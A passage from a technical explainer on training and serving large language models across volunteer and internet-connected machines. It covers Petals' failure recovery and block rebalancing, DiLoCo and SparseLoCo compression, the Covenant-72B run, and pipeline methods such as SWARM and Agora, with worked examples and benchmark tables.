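Borzunov and colleagues compared the three methods on a smaller version of BLOOM with 7.1 billion parameters. They split its 30 blocks among four GTX 1080 Ti gaming cards in one computer and reset stages at random, so that each message to the next stage failed with a fixed probability. The table gives the average speed over 50 runs for 1,024 tokens, in tokens per second.

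| Method | No failures | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caches, restart after a failure | 15.5 | 11.8 | 0.48 | unfinished after an hour |
| No caches | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Two caches | 10.7 | 10.7 | 7.76 | 2.17 |

Without failures, the two-cache method was about 30 per cent slower than ordinary generation, which Borzunov and colleagues attribute to less mature code. Restarting was still slightly faster when one message in 10,000 failed. At one in 1,000, the two-cache method was 16 times faster than restarting, and at one in 100 it was the only method to exceed one token per second. Its advantage was smaller for short texts. With 128 tokens and one failure in 100 messages, it generated 3.38 tokens per second, compared with 3.44 for generation without caches.

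Petals reached 0.83 tokens a second across Europe and North America. At that speed, one failure in 1,000 messages means that each server drops out about once every 20 minutes, and one in 10,000 means about once every three hours and 20 minutes. So for a chain of four servers whose owners stay for hours, restarting after a failure would be nearly as good as Petals' recovery method. But with 24 servers and one failure in 10,000 messages, a 1,024-token reply has less than a 9 per cent chance of finishing without a failure.

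All four cards were in the same computer with no limit on bandwidth, so resending the inputs took almost no time. On home connections it would still add only a second or two to the 20 minutes that the full BLOOM needs to generate 1,024 tokens at 0.83 tokens a second. The experiment is less informative about how long a client waits before giving up on a server that stops responding. In a separate check, Borzunov and colleagues shut down random servers during inference and fine-tuning and confirmed that the outputs and gradients were correct, but they don't report speeds.

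The public code did not always match the algorithm. The GitHub user oldcpple (2024), in *Petals doesn't deal with server failure properly*, described a private swarm of ten RTX 2080 Ti cards with at least two servers for every block. When the testers disconnected one server during a reply, the client found a replacement and then crashed. The replacement's session received the saved inputs but began counting tokens from zero, so a consistency check failed. A Petals developer could not reproduce the crash in about ten attempts on a small test swarm, but later confirmed that the bug broke fault tolerance. The lead developer believed the team had introduced the bug while reorganising the code.

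oldcpple changed a few lines, and in tens of examples the repaired system then gave the same text with and without a failure. That supports the algorithm, though anyone running the unrepaired code could not rely on it. The developers had not fixed the bug when they last commented on the report, some time after mid-July 2024. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, put the last change to the Petals code at 7 September 2024 when it checked in April 2025.

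### Which blocks a server takes

Petals recovers quickly only if another server already holds the missing blocks. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) argues that a failure in a data centre mainly reduces the capacity ready to serve requests, because restarting the serving software can take several minutes, and that the lost progress of individual requests matters much less. In most of the failures it analysed over 18 weeks, the software crashed but the GPU stayed healthy. When a volunteer switches off a PC, the swarm loses the GPU as well, and a new server needs a few minutes to load its blocks. Petals therefore tries to spread its servers so that no part of the model depends on too few of them.

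Before joining for the first time, a server measures how many tokens per second its internet connection can carry and how many its GPU can process, and takes the lower number as its throughput. It normally loads as many consecutive blocks as fit in its memory, since gaps between its blocks would add network trips to every reply. To choose them, it reads the shared table and adds up the throughput of all the servers holding or loading each block. The block with the lowest total limits the speed of the whole model.

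The server then considers every interval of the right length. It sorts each interval's totals from lowest to highest and compares the sorted lists by their first entries, then by their second entries if the first are equal, and so on. It chooses the interval whose list ranks lowest, or the leftmost one if several are tied.

For example, a model might have six blocks with throughputs of 50, 20, 20, 40, 10 and 30 tokens a second. A new server with room for two blocks and a throughput of 25 joins, and then a second server of the same kind arrives.

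| Interval | Sorted totals for the first newcomer | Sorted totals for the second newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks 1–2 | 20, 50 | 20, 50 |
| Blocks 2–3 | 20, 20 | **20, 20** |
| Blocks 3–4 | 20, 40 | 20, 40 |
| Blocks 4–5 | 10, 40 | 35, 40 |
| Blocks 5–6 | **10, 30** | 35, 55 |

Two intervals contain block 5, the weakest. The first newcomer chooses blocks 5 and 6 over blocks 4 and 5, because block 6 is at 30 tokens a second and block 4 is at 40. This raises block 5 to 35 and block 6 to 55, and the model's throughput rises from 10 to 20, the level of blocks 2 and 3. The second newcomer takes blocks 2 and 3 and raises both to 45. Block 5 is now the weakest again, so the model's throughput is 35 tokens a second. If the first newcomer had added only 5 tokens a second, block 5 would have stayed the weakest and the second newcomer would have chosen blocks 5 and 6 too.

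This rule is greedy, meaning that each server makes the choice that is best at the time, without planning for later arrivals. Borzunov and colleagues knew of no fast method that always finds the best assignment. In test cases where they tried every possible assignment, the greedy rule usually reached 90 to 100 per cent of the best throughput. The rule does not account for the distance between servers, so high total throughput for every block does not guarantee a chain with short round trips.

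### Moving to other blocks

A server's original blocks can become a poor choice as other servers leave. If the first newcomer in the example goes offline, block 5 falls back to 10 tokens a second and block 6 to 30. Suppose one server on blocks 1 and 2 has a throughput of 20. If it moves to blocks 5 and 6, they rise to 30 and 50, while blocks 1 and 2 drop to 30 and 25. Block 2 is then the weakest, at 25, so the model runs two and a half times as fast as before the move.

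Each Petals server periodically checks whether to make such a move, a process called rebalancing. It subtracts its own throughput from the totals and applies the rule a newcomer would use. If the rule points to a different interval, the server simulates how the other servers would respond to its move and what throughput the swarm would end up with. It moves only if that would be at least 20 per cent higher than the present throughput. In a swarm that processes 35 tokens a second, for example, a server moves only if the simulated result is at least 42.

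Without a threshold, servers could keep swapping places for tiny gains. A server that changes blocks discards its attention caches, so clients in the middle of a reply have to recover as if the server had failed. The threshold also limits the number of moves, because any fixed group of servers has a maximum throughput and each series of moves must multiply the current throughput by at least 1.2. A swarm that starts at 10 tokens a second and could reach at most 60 can therefore go through no more than nine such series, since 1.2^10 is more than six. After that, the servers stay put until enough others join or leave. Borzunov and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they simulated thousands of servers with different throughputs.

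That limit assumes that each server has accurate information and that the others move as predicted. These assumptions did not always hold in the public swarm. When a server leaves, others may switch blocks, and their old blocks may be unavailable while they load the new ones. According to BigScience, excessive switching caused downtime before version 1.1.1, which stopped servers from switching if that would leave the swarm without a complete chain.

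Where possible, the same version kept the shared table's notices on machines that others could reach directly. If nobody can read the notices for a block, the block seems to have no servers, and many servers may move to fill a gap that does not exist. A later proposal, *mitigate unnecessary swarm rebalancing*, would have made each server repeat its check twice over two to three minutes before moving, but the developers left it open. This delay would prevent some unnecessary moves, but real gaps would take longer to fill.

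### A simulated swarm with a daily cycle

Borzunov and colleagues tested the balancing rules on 206 virtual machines that represented servers for a 70-block model like BLOOM. They drew each server's throughput at random from 0 to 100 tokens a second and its capacity from 1 to 10 blocks. The servers followed fixed schedules that imitated a daily cycle, with 100 to 110 of them active at the peak and 15 to 25 at the lowest point. Every peak had a different mix of servers.

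An average capacity of 5.5 blocks gives the swarm room for about eight copies of the model at the peak. At the lowest point there is room for only 1.2 to 2 copies, so even a few badly placed servers can leave a block without anyone to run it. The researchers compared four strategies:

- **Random placement:** each server loaded a random interval and kept it. The swarm had no complete chain, and so no throughput, most of the time.
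- **Balancing newcomers only:** servers chose blocks by the greedy rule when they joined and never moved. Throughput was reasonable while servers were arriving but fell quickly when they began to leave.
- **Full balancing:** servers also checked every minute whether to move. The swarm always had a complete chain, and its throughput was mostly within 10 to 15 per cent of the upper bound.
- **Upper bound:** a calculation reassigned all the servers in the best possible way every minute. No real swarm could do this, because servers would have to load different blocks every minute.

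The difference between the second and third strategies shows why rebalancing is necessary. New servers can fill gaps only when they join, and in the evening of a daily cycle more servers leave than join. Borzunov and colleagues also varied the threshold. At 1 per cent, servers changed blocks very often. Higher thresholds gave slightly lower throughput at the peaks but needed relatively few changes, and the team chose 20 per cent as a reasonable compromise.

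The simulation used no GPUs, to save money, and the servers' speeds were numbers in a program. It therefore tested how well the rules assign blocks, not how fast a real swarm of that size would generate text. The smooth daily cycle is a guess about volunteers' habits. Real volunteers might join in large numbers after a news story and gradually leave over the following weeks, or a power cut might remove many servers in one region at once. The rules could respond to either, but only if the remaining servers together had enough memory for all 70 blocks.

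### Repeating a failed fine-tuning step

Fine-tuning doesn't require rebuilding caches when a server fails. The client can repeat the failed pass on a replacement server, and the result is still correct because the servers' parameters never change and the client updates its own only after the gradients come back. If a swarm instead trains the shared model itself, the servers' parameters change at every step, and recent changes can be lost when a machine disappears.

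## Training when every machine holds the whole model

In data parallelism, every worker holds the whole model, so when one disappears, the swarm loses only what that worker computed since its last exchange with the others. But each worker needs a great deal of memory and bandwidth, and researchers have made much more progress on reducing the bandwidth than the memory.

### The cost of one exchange

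Suppose several workers train a model of 8 billion parameters over links that carry 200 Mbit/s in each direction, which is fast for a home upload. The gradient has one number for each parameter. At four bytes per number, sending it once takes:

- 8 billion × 4 bytes = 32 GB = 256 gigabits
- 256 gigabits / 200 Mbit/s = 1,280 seconds, or about 21 minutes

In all-reduce, the standard averaging method, workers pass on partial sums and then the finished averages. Each link therefore carries about twice as much data as the gradient contains, and the exchange takes about 43 minutes. Ordinary data parallelism needs one exchange per optimizer step. The exchanges alone would take almost nine years over 110,000 steps, and the Covenant-72B run had more steps than that.

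Home links are a thousand times slower than cluster links. *Training Transformers Together*, a guide to collaborative training, lists ways to close this gap, including larger batches, which cut traffic by a factor of 4 to 16, and compressed gradients, which cut it by a factor of 4 to 32. Together they cut traffic by a factor of 16 to 512, so closing the gap also requires other savings, such as using a model with fewer parameters.

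### Larger batches and a small model

The 2021 open collaboration by Diskin and colleagues used both of these savings. In their system, DeDLOC, each machine adds up gradients at its own pace until the swarm has processed a very large batch. The machines then average their gradients and take one optimizer step together. This is mathematically the same as large-batch training on a cluster, however many machines take part. To avoid waiting, each machine starts on the next batch while the exchange is running, so its gradients are always one step out of date.

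The slower of the two activities sets the pace:

steps per second = the smaller of (examples processed per second / batch size) and (slowest machine's averaging rate / number of parameters)

DeDLOC divides the work by solving an optimization problem about twice a minute to decide which machines compute gradients, which average other machines' gradients, and which do both. A machine with a fast link and no GPU can still help by averaging. In a test with 16 cloud GPUs, training was about 2.5 times slower over links of 50 to 200 Mbit/s than over 25 Gbit/s links. Dividing the work according to bandwidth sped up the slow setup by about 47 per cent. With four extra machines that only averaged gradients and eight that trained part-time, the slow setup reached 74 per cent of the speed on fast links.

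For the real run, Diskin and colleagues recruited 30 Bengali speakers and 10 other volunteers to train sahajBERT, a model that learns Bengali by filling in missing words. The volunteers contributed 91 devices, some of them through free cloud services, and usually between 15 and 35 were active at once. The researchers added 16 cloud GPUs. Training took eight days and was 1.8 times as fast as on eight V100 data-centre GPUs. The average volunteer device used 6.95 GB of traffic an hour, or about 15 Mbit/s, which is comparable to high-quality video streaming.

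sahajBERT scored 95.5 on recognising names in Bengali text and 92.0 on sorting news articles. XLM-R, a multilingual model that its developers trained on about 500 data-centre GPUs, scored 96.5 and 90.1. That is a good result for a volunteer project, but the model had only 17 million parameters, because its design reuses the same parameters in every block. Its gradient takes up 68 MB, which a 100 Mbit/s link carries in under six seconds. A model of 8 billion parameters has about 470 times as many, and larger batches can't make up that difference.

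### Many steps between exchanges

Later systems exchange far less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each worker take hundreds of optimizer steps alone before it sends anything. One round runs like this:

1. All *R* workers start from the same parameters, θ.
2. Worker *r* takes *H* ordinary optimizer steps on its own share of the data and ends with parameters θ*ᵣ*. These are called inner steps.
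3. The worker subtracts its final parameters from the starting ones: Δ*ᵣ* = θ − θ*ᵣ*. This difference is called a pseudo-gradient, because the next steps treat it as if it were a gradient.
4. The workers average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ*ᵣ* + … ) / *R*.
5. Every worker applies the same outer update, θ_new = θ − α × Δ, where α is the outer learning rate, and starts the next round from θ_new.

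For example, suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and two workers finish their inner steps with 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average to 0.08. With α = 1, the new value is 0.92, the average of the two workers' results. This plain version is federated averaging, an older method for training on data that must stay on its owners' devices. DiLoCo replaces the plain outer update with Nesterov momentum, which also takes earlier pseudo-gradients into account, so that movement in a consistent direction builds up. The inner steps use AdamW, the most common optimizer for language models.

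The main risk is that the copies drift apart between exchanges because each worker sees different data, and averaging very different models may produce a poor one. Douillard and colleagues tested this with a 150-million-parameter model. After 24,000 ordinary training steps, they continued training in several ways for another 64,000 steps and measured perplexity, a score for how uncertain the model is about the next token (lower is better).

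| Method | Exchanges | Training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | none | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight workers, exchanging at every step | 64,000 | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight workers with DiLoCo, *H* = 500 | 128 | 1× | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | none | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo slightly outperformed the ordinary method with 500 times fewer exchanges. Raising *H* from 50 to 1,000 steps cut traffic by a factor of 20, but the added drift made perplexity 2.9 per cent worse. Adding workers brought diminishing returns, and going from 8 to 64 improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* roughly estimates that training across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as centralised training for the same result.

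These models were small, with 60 to 400 million parameters, and they were trained on an unusually large amount of data for their size. At 512 texts of 1,024 tokens per step, even a single worker processed about 300 tokens for every parameter of the 150-million-parameter model, compared with about 15 for Covenant-72B. The experiment showed that rare exchanges can work, but testing whether they work for a large model with much less data per parameter required larger runs.

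### The first large runs

In July 2024, Prime Intellect released *OpenDiLoCo*, an open-source version of the method. Later that year the company used the method to train INTELLECT-1, which the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes as the first globally trained language model with 10 billion parameters. The GPUs came from companies such as Hugging Face and Arcee AI, and from individuals, many of whom used pseudonyms. According to *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), the software tracked machines as they joined and left, and machines could fetch a recent copy of the model directly from one another.

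Lidin and colleagues report that, at the run's peak, about 14 sites with eight H100 data-centre GPUs each took 100 inner steps per round. Computing took about 38 minutes and the exchange about 8.3, so the GPUs spent 82 per cent of the time on training. The sites sent each number in their pseudo-gradients as one byte instead of four. At four bytes, the exchange would have taken about half an hour, if its length depended only on the amount of data.

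In Lidin and colleagues' tests, the finished INTELLECT-1 model scored 32.7 per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, while the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a smaller model trained in a data centre, scored 41.7 per cent. Part of the gap may come from the amount of training data, since Meta trained Llama 2 on twice as many tokens.

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* presents Psyche, a network for training on mixed hardware around the world. The workers training its 40-billion-parameter model, Consilience, exchange heavily compressed updates at every step. Partway through the run, the model scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, about what random guessing would give with four options. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports on a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score for each attempt. Different machines can generate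 attempts without waiting for each other, so this kind of training tolerates slow links better. But it only improves an existing language model, which someone has to train first.

### Compressing the pseudo-gradient

Exchanging less often is not enough on home links. If the 8-billion-parameter model needs ten seconds per step, 500 steps take 83 minutes, and the 43-minute exchange that follows still wastes a third of the total time. Exchanging even less often would increase drift, so the other option is to send less data each time.

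Covenant-72B used a method called SparseLoCo, which sends only the largest changes. It cuts each pseudo-gradient into chunks of 4,096 numbers, keeps the 64 largest in each chunk, ignoring signs, and rounds those to 2 bits. Discarding 98 per cent of the numbers would normally damage training, because a parameter with a small but steady change might never get an update. SparseLoCo prevents this with error feedback. Each worker stores whatever it did not send and adds it to its next pseudo-gradient:

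- sent: Δ̂*ᵣ* = Q(Top-k(β × *eᵣ* + Δ*ᵣ*))
- left over: *eᵣ*(next) = β × *eᵣ* + Δ*ᵣ* − Δ̂*ᵣ*

Here *eᵣ* is the leftover from earlier rounds, Top-k keeps the largest numbers, Q rounds them, and β, a number slightly below 1 (0.95 in Covenant-72B), shrinks old leftovers each round. The workers then average the sent values and apply the same outer update as before, θ_new = θ − α × Δ̂, where Δ̂ is the average.

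The following example has a chunk of four parameters and sends only one number per round. For simplicity, it leaves out the rounding.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Parameter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, pseudo-gradient | **0.50** (sent) | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| Leftover × 0.95 | 0 | 0.285 | −0.095 | 0.038 |
| Round 2, pseudo-gradient | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| Round 2, with leftover | 0.40 | **0.535** (sent) | −0.195 | 0.078 |

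Without the leftovers, the worker would have sent parameter 1 again in round 2 and still not sent parameter 2. A leftover loses half its size in about 14 rounds, so Lidin and colleagues' claim that error feedback allows heavy compression without information loss is only approximately true.

Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the chunk, because 12 bits can distinguish 4,096 positions. A chunk therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, compared with 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits uncompressed, a compression ratio of 146. The theoretical minimum for the positions is about 7.4 bits each, which would raise the ratio to about 219, but Lidin and colleagues found that encoding them that compactly took too much time.

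For the 8-billion-parameter model, each compressed pseudo-gradient is about 219 MB. At 200 Mbit/s, a worker can upload its pseudo-gradient in 9 seconds and download those of 19 other workers in under three minutes. It does this only once every 30 steps, whereas uncompressed data parallelism would spend 43 minutes on communication at every step. However, each worker has to download every other worker's pseudo-gradient separately, so the traffic grows with the size of the swarm.

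### Covenant-72B

In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues reported on Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The run was permissionless, meaning anyone who met the technical requirements could join without approval. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience had admitted only approved participants.

In each round, every contributor computed for a fixed 20 minutes, enough for 30 inner steps, and uploaded its compressed pseudo-gradient to its own space on a cloud storage service. A validator program scored the submissions and selected up to 20. All the contributors then downloaded the selected submissions and applied the same update. Contributors didn't need to connect to each other directly, so firewalls were not a problem.

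Contributors could come and go between rounds. On average, 24.4 submitted work in each round and the validator selected 16.9 submissions, so when one contributor left, another could usually take its place. At least 70 took part over the whole run. The organisers had scheduled the inner learning rate to fall gradually, but there were fewer contributors than expected, and the model would have reached the end of the schedule before seeing enough text. So around step 80,000, they held the rate constant for 13,500 steps. When the model's error stopped improving after step 110,000, they lowered the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65.

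Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds per round, so the GPUs were training 94.5 per cent of the time. They also report that each contributor used at most 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads, but at those speeds the exchange would have taken much longer. A compressed pseudo-gradient of this model is about 2 GB, which takes more than two minutes to upload at 110 Mbit/s. Downloading the 19 other contributors' pseudo-gradients at 500 Mbit/s takes about ten minutes. The GPUs would then have been training for less than two-thirds of the time. The reported time would make sense if the limits were in megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast and more than most home connections can provide.

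The table compares the finished model, before any fine-tuning, with two models of similar size trained in data centres and with the models from the two earlier internet runs. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and all five models were tested without examples in the prompt.

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65B) | Llama 2 (70B) | INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Consilience (40B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
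| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 71.8 | 55.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 43.8 | 35.2 |
| HellaSwag (likely endings) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
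| WinoGrande (who or what a word refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 | 57.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 | 24.2 |

Covenant-72B is clearly better than the earlier models trained over the internet and close to the two data-centre models. It beats K2 on three of the seven tests and Llama 2 on two. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, because the models differ in their data, tokenizers and training recipes. Covenant-72B's training also ended with 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality text, including instructions, code and mathematics, which raised its scores on harder tasks and slightly lowered some on easier ones. Its lead on MMLU may therefore come more from the data than from the training method. A stricter test would train the same 72-billion-parameter model on the same data in a data centre, but that would cost about as much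 as the original run.

The comparison models were also old by 2026. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, almost 14 times as many as were used for Covenant-72B. The run shows that training over the internet can produce a model about as good as an older data-centre model of the same size.

Lidin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for conversation on 14.8 billion tokens, separately from the swarm. The chat version scored 64.7 per cent on a test of following instructions, ahead of the chat versions of K2 (45.5) and Llama 2 (40.7). On grade-school mathematics it scored 63.9, behind K2's 79.0 but ahead of Llama 2's 52.2.

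### Why contributors needed eight B200s

Each contributor to Covenant-72B needed a data-centre server with eight B200 GPUs, and some provided more than eight. Anyone who owned or rented such a server could join without permission, but home hardware was not enough.

The reason is memory. During training, a worker stores four numbers for every parameter: the parameter itself, its gradient, and two running averages that AdamW uses to set the size of each step. At four bytes per number, that is 16 bytes per parameter, or about 1,150 GB for 72 billion parameters. Eight B200s have roughly 1,400 GB in total. The error-feedback leftovers would take another 288 GB, leaving no room for activations. Covenant-72B's software therefore keeps the leftovers in main memory while the GPUs compute. During the exchange, it moves AdamW's averages out and the leftovers in, then swaps them back while the pseudo-gradients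 are being sent.

At 16 bytes per parameter, a gaming GPU with 24 GB of memory, such as the RTX 4090, can train a model of at most 1.5 billion parameters, even before counting activations. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 128 GB. Storing numbers with fewer bits or moving some of them to main memory raises the limit, but moving them slows every step. Compressing the pseudo-gradient reduces what a worker sends but not what it stores, and error feedback adds one more stored number per parameter. Senghaas (2025) points out that DiLoCo's need for a full copy of the model restricts the training of large models to people with high-performance hardware.

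Trials on smaller machines therefore use much smaller models. Luo and colleagues tested their central-server design at several university sites. The server holds the main copy of the model, and each site trains on its own for a while, sends the server its parameter changes, and downloads a fresh copy. Sites do not wait for each other, so a slow one does not hold up the rest. Training was stable for GPT-2 Medium and a Llama 3 model of about a billion parameters.

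### A model small enough for gaming PCs

CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* is small enough for every machine to hold the whole model. The project, which appeared in 2026, invites ordinary people to train one shared language model on their own computers. Crowd-v1 has 24 blocks and handles texts of up to 2,048 tokens. Its published dimensions give 657,787,392 parameters, more than a third of them in the table that turns tokens into numbers. The project's page also lists 502 million parameters and a 1.0 GB weight file. Those two figures agree at two bytes per parameter, so they may come from an earlier version of the design.

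Training Crowd-v1 takes about 10.5 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, which fits on a 12 GB gaming GPU if the batches are small. SparseLoCo's compression would reduce each pseudo-gradient to 18 MB, which a 200 Mbit/s link would carry in less than a second. CrowdGPT's client software combines participants' work, but the method is not described with the model.

So far the project has released only an untrained starting model. CrowdGPT generated its parameters randomly from a fixed seed and published them with checksums, so that every participant can confirm that they start from the same model. CrowdGPT warns that the model can't yet be expected to write coherent text. There are no test results to compare with those of sahajBERT or Covenant-72B.

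## Training when each machine holds part of the model

A gaming GPU with 24 GB of memory can train a model of at most about 1.5 billion parameters if it has to hold the whole model. To train a larger one, a swarm of such GPUs has to split the model among them, as Petals does. Training a split model is harder than generating text with one, because the parameters change at every step and each message carries the activations of thousands of tokens instead of one.

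### Learning@home

Ryabinin and Gusev designed Learning@home in 2020 around mixture-of-experts models. Every volunteer's PC holds some of the experts, the model's alternative sub-networks, and lists them in a distributed hash table. Each layer of the model then works like this:

1. On the machine that feeds in the data, a small scoring network picks the experts best suited to the input. The experts sit on a grid, and the network scores rows and columns separately, so 2,000 scores are enough to rank a million experts on a 1,000 × 1,000 grid.
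2. The machine looks up who holds the chosen experts, sends them the input and takes a weighted average of their outputs.
3. If an expert does not respond, the machine leaves it out and scales up the other weights so that they still add up to one.
4. In the backward pass, each expert receives its gradient and updates its own parameters at once.

If a machine goes missing, the layer loses one of its several outputs, but the computation continues. Each machine that feeds batches into the model keeps many in progress at once, so it has work to do during network delays. By the time a gradient comes back, other batches may have changed the parameters it applies to. This does less harm than in an ordinary neural network because two batches seldom use the same experts.

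Ryabinin and Gusev tested throughput with 224 blocks on four GTX 1080 gaming cards. It hardly fell under simulated delays of nearly 200 milliseconds, while a conventional pipeline's throughput dropped quickly. They also trained a small language model with 256 experts in 16 layers, using four experts per layer. This test had an average delay of one second and a 10 per cent failure rate. The failures slightly improved the result, probably because they kept the model from memorising a very small data set.

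These were small tests, and lookups would take longer in a real swarm. Finding four experts took 317 milliseconds in a table spread over 100 machines and 764 milliseconds over 10,000. At the larger size, lookups alone would take about 12 seconds per forward pass for a 16-layer model. The method also needs a link of at least 1 Gbit/s, according to a later paper that Ryabinin co-wrote, and it works only for models built from experts.

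### Why wider models suit slow links

*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) examines the conditions under which an ordinary pipeline can run over slow links. It builds on the observation that as a model gets wider, the amount of computation grows faster than the amount of data to send. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes on the order of *n*³ operations, but the result has only *n*² numbers to send. The paper calls this the square-cube law.

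For a transformer, let *d* be the width, which is how many numbers represent each token, and let a stage have *L* blocks. A block has roughly 12*d*² parameters, and the GPU multiplies each token's numbers by nearly all of them once. So, for each token in a forward pass:

- computing in the stage: about 12 × *L* × *d*² multiplications
- traffic out of the stage: *d* numbers
- computing per number sent: about 12 × *L* × *d*

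A stage of four blocks with a width of 5,120 does about 246,000 multiplications for every number it sends. Doubling the width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computing, so the GPU computes for twice as long per number sent. This estimate leaves out attention between tokens, which adds computing but no traffic.

Ryabinin and colleagues checked this on V100 data-centre GPUs, each running one block on a 512-token text, with 500 Mbit/s links. The table shows the percentage of time the GPUs spent computing.

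| Round-trip time | BERT-base (width 768) | Width 4,096 | GPT-3 (width 12,288) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added delay | 18.0 | 32.1 | 82.1 |
| 50 ms | 4.9 | 20.1 | 70.3 |
| 100 ms | 2.8 | 14.9 | 60.2 |
| 200 ms | 1.5 | 10.1 | 48.5 |

They also compared their pipeline with running the whole model on every worker by offloading. With network delays of about 100 milliseconds, 16 workers took 187 minutes to put a large batch through four blocks as wide as GPT-3's using the pipeline, and 273 minutes using offloading. At a width of 4,096, offloading was faster, taking 34 minutes to the pipeline's 48.

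Several kinds of overhead do not shrink as the model grows. Network latency per message stays the same, and although it matters less when computations take longer, each extra stage adds more messages. Replicas of a stage must average their parameters, and because the number of parameters and the amount of computation both grow with *d*², averaging takes the same share of the time at any width. The amount of data a new machine must download also grows with *d*².

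Memory is the most serious limit for home machines. The square-cube law assumes that a stage keeps its *L* blocks as they get wider, which a GPU with fixed memory cannot do. A card that can barely hold four blocks of width 5,120 can hold only one of width 10,240. It then does the same computing per token but sends twice as many numbers, so the ratio of computing to communication halves. A single GPT-3 block has 1.8 billion parameters and needs 29 GB to train at 16 bytes each, more than a 24 GB card has. The square-cube law therefore works best for large models on large GPUs, or on workers that keep some of their data in main memory.

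SWARM parallelism, which Ryabinin and colleagues built on this argument, replaces the fixed pipeline with temporary ones. For each batch, a program picks one worker at every stage, favouring faster workers. Their main test ran for about four weeks on 400 T4 GPUs in cheap cloud machines that the provider could reclaim at any time, and the model learned about as well as one trained on 128 A100s. The model trained on the T4s used each block's parameters 16 times, so it had only 1.01 billion parameters but did as much computing as a model with 13 billion. This saves memory, which makes it easier to take advantage of the square-cube law. With shared parameters, the T4s reached 92 per cent of the speed they would have had on a perfect network, compared with 46 per cent with ordinary blocks.

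### How Agora trains a split model

Agora, the system that Pluralis Research built for Pluralis-8B, keeps the temporary pipelines of SWARM parallelism and compresses the traffic much more. Avraham and colleagues describe two kinds of machine. A worker has a GPU and holds one stage. A trainer needs no GPU and holds no parameters, but it routes texts through the stages. Pluralis-8B has 32 blocks in seven stages: six blocks at each end, and five middle stages with four blocks each. One text of 4,096 tokens goes through them like this:

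1. A trainer sends the text to a worker in the first stage, which returns its activations.
2. The trainer saves a copy and forwards the activations to a worker in the next stage, and so on to the last stage, which calculates the loss, the measure of the model's error.
3. The trainer then goes through the stages in reverse. It sends each worker the saved input again, together with the gradient from the stage above.
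4. The worker repeats its forward pass, because it kept nothing from the first one, and works out the gradients for its own parameters. It stores those and returns the gradient for its input.
5. When the workers of a stage have processed 2,048 texts between them, each takes an optimizer step with the gradients that it has collected itself.

Like a Petals client, the trainer relays activations and keeps copies of them. Trainers choose workers by speed and skip those that fail. No participant ever holds the complete model, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* builds on this to withhold the full weights from participants.

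Each trainer has only one text in progress at a time. About 745 trainers were active during the run and together completed about 41 texts a second, so each text took about 18 seconds to go through the model and back. The stages' median computing times for both directions add up to only about 4.4 seconds, and the rest was spent on network transfer and queuing. An 18-second delay would be too long for a chat, but it hardly matters in training, because the texts in a batch do not depend on one another and the workers can compute one while others are in transit.

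Most training software limits the overall size of the gradient, which requires the size of every stage's gradient before any stage can update. Agora avoids this by applying a separate limit of 1/√7 ≈ 0.378 at each stage, so that seven stages at their limits would together just reach the usual maximum of 1. The last stage's limit is twice as high because its gradients are consistently larger.

### Fitting activations through a home connection

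The activations of one 4,096-token text in Pluralis-8B form a table of 4,096 rows and 5,120 columns. At 32 bits per number, sending it once takes:

- 4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits = 671 Mbit
- 671 Mbit / 200 Mbit/s = 3.4 seconds

A worker in a middle stage downloads three such tables per text: its input, the same input again for the backward pass, and the gradient. The downloads take ten seconds, compared with roughly half a second for the computation.

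Sending only the largest numbers works for pseudo-gradients because a worker can send the rest in a later round. Activations cannot be corrected later, because the next stage computes with whatever arrives, and each further stage adds more distortion. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan et al., 2025) avoids the distortion by changing the model so that its activations contain little information that the next stage does not already have.

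Their method uses the fact that a transformer block adds to the activations it receives and does not replace them. The activations after any block are the starting numbers for each token plus everything that the blocks so far have added. Each block makes its additions through two output matrices. If the rows of all these matrices lie in one small subspace, meaning that they are all combinations of the same few directions, then every sum of additions lies in it too. A stage needs to send only one coordinate per direction:

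- sent: *C* = (*X* − *F*) × *U*
- rebuilt: *X* = *C* × *U*ᵀ + *F*

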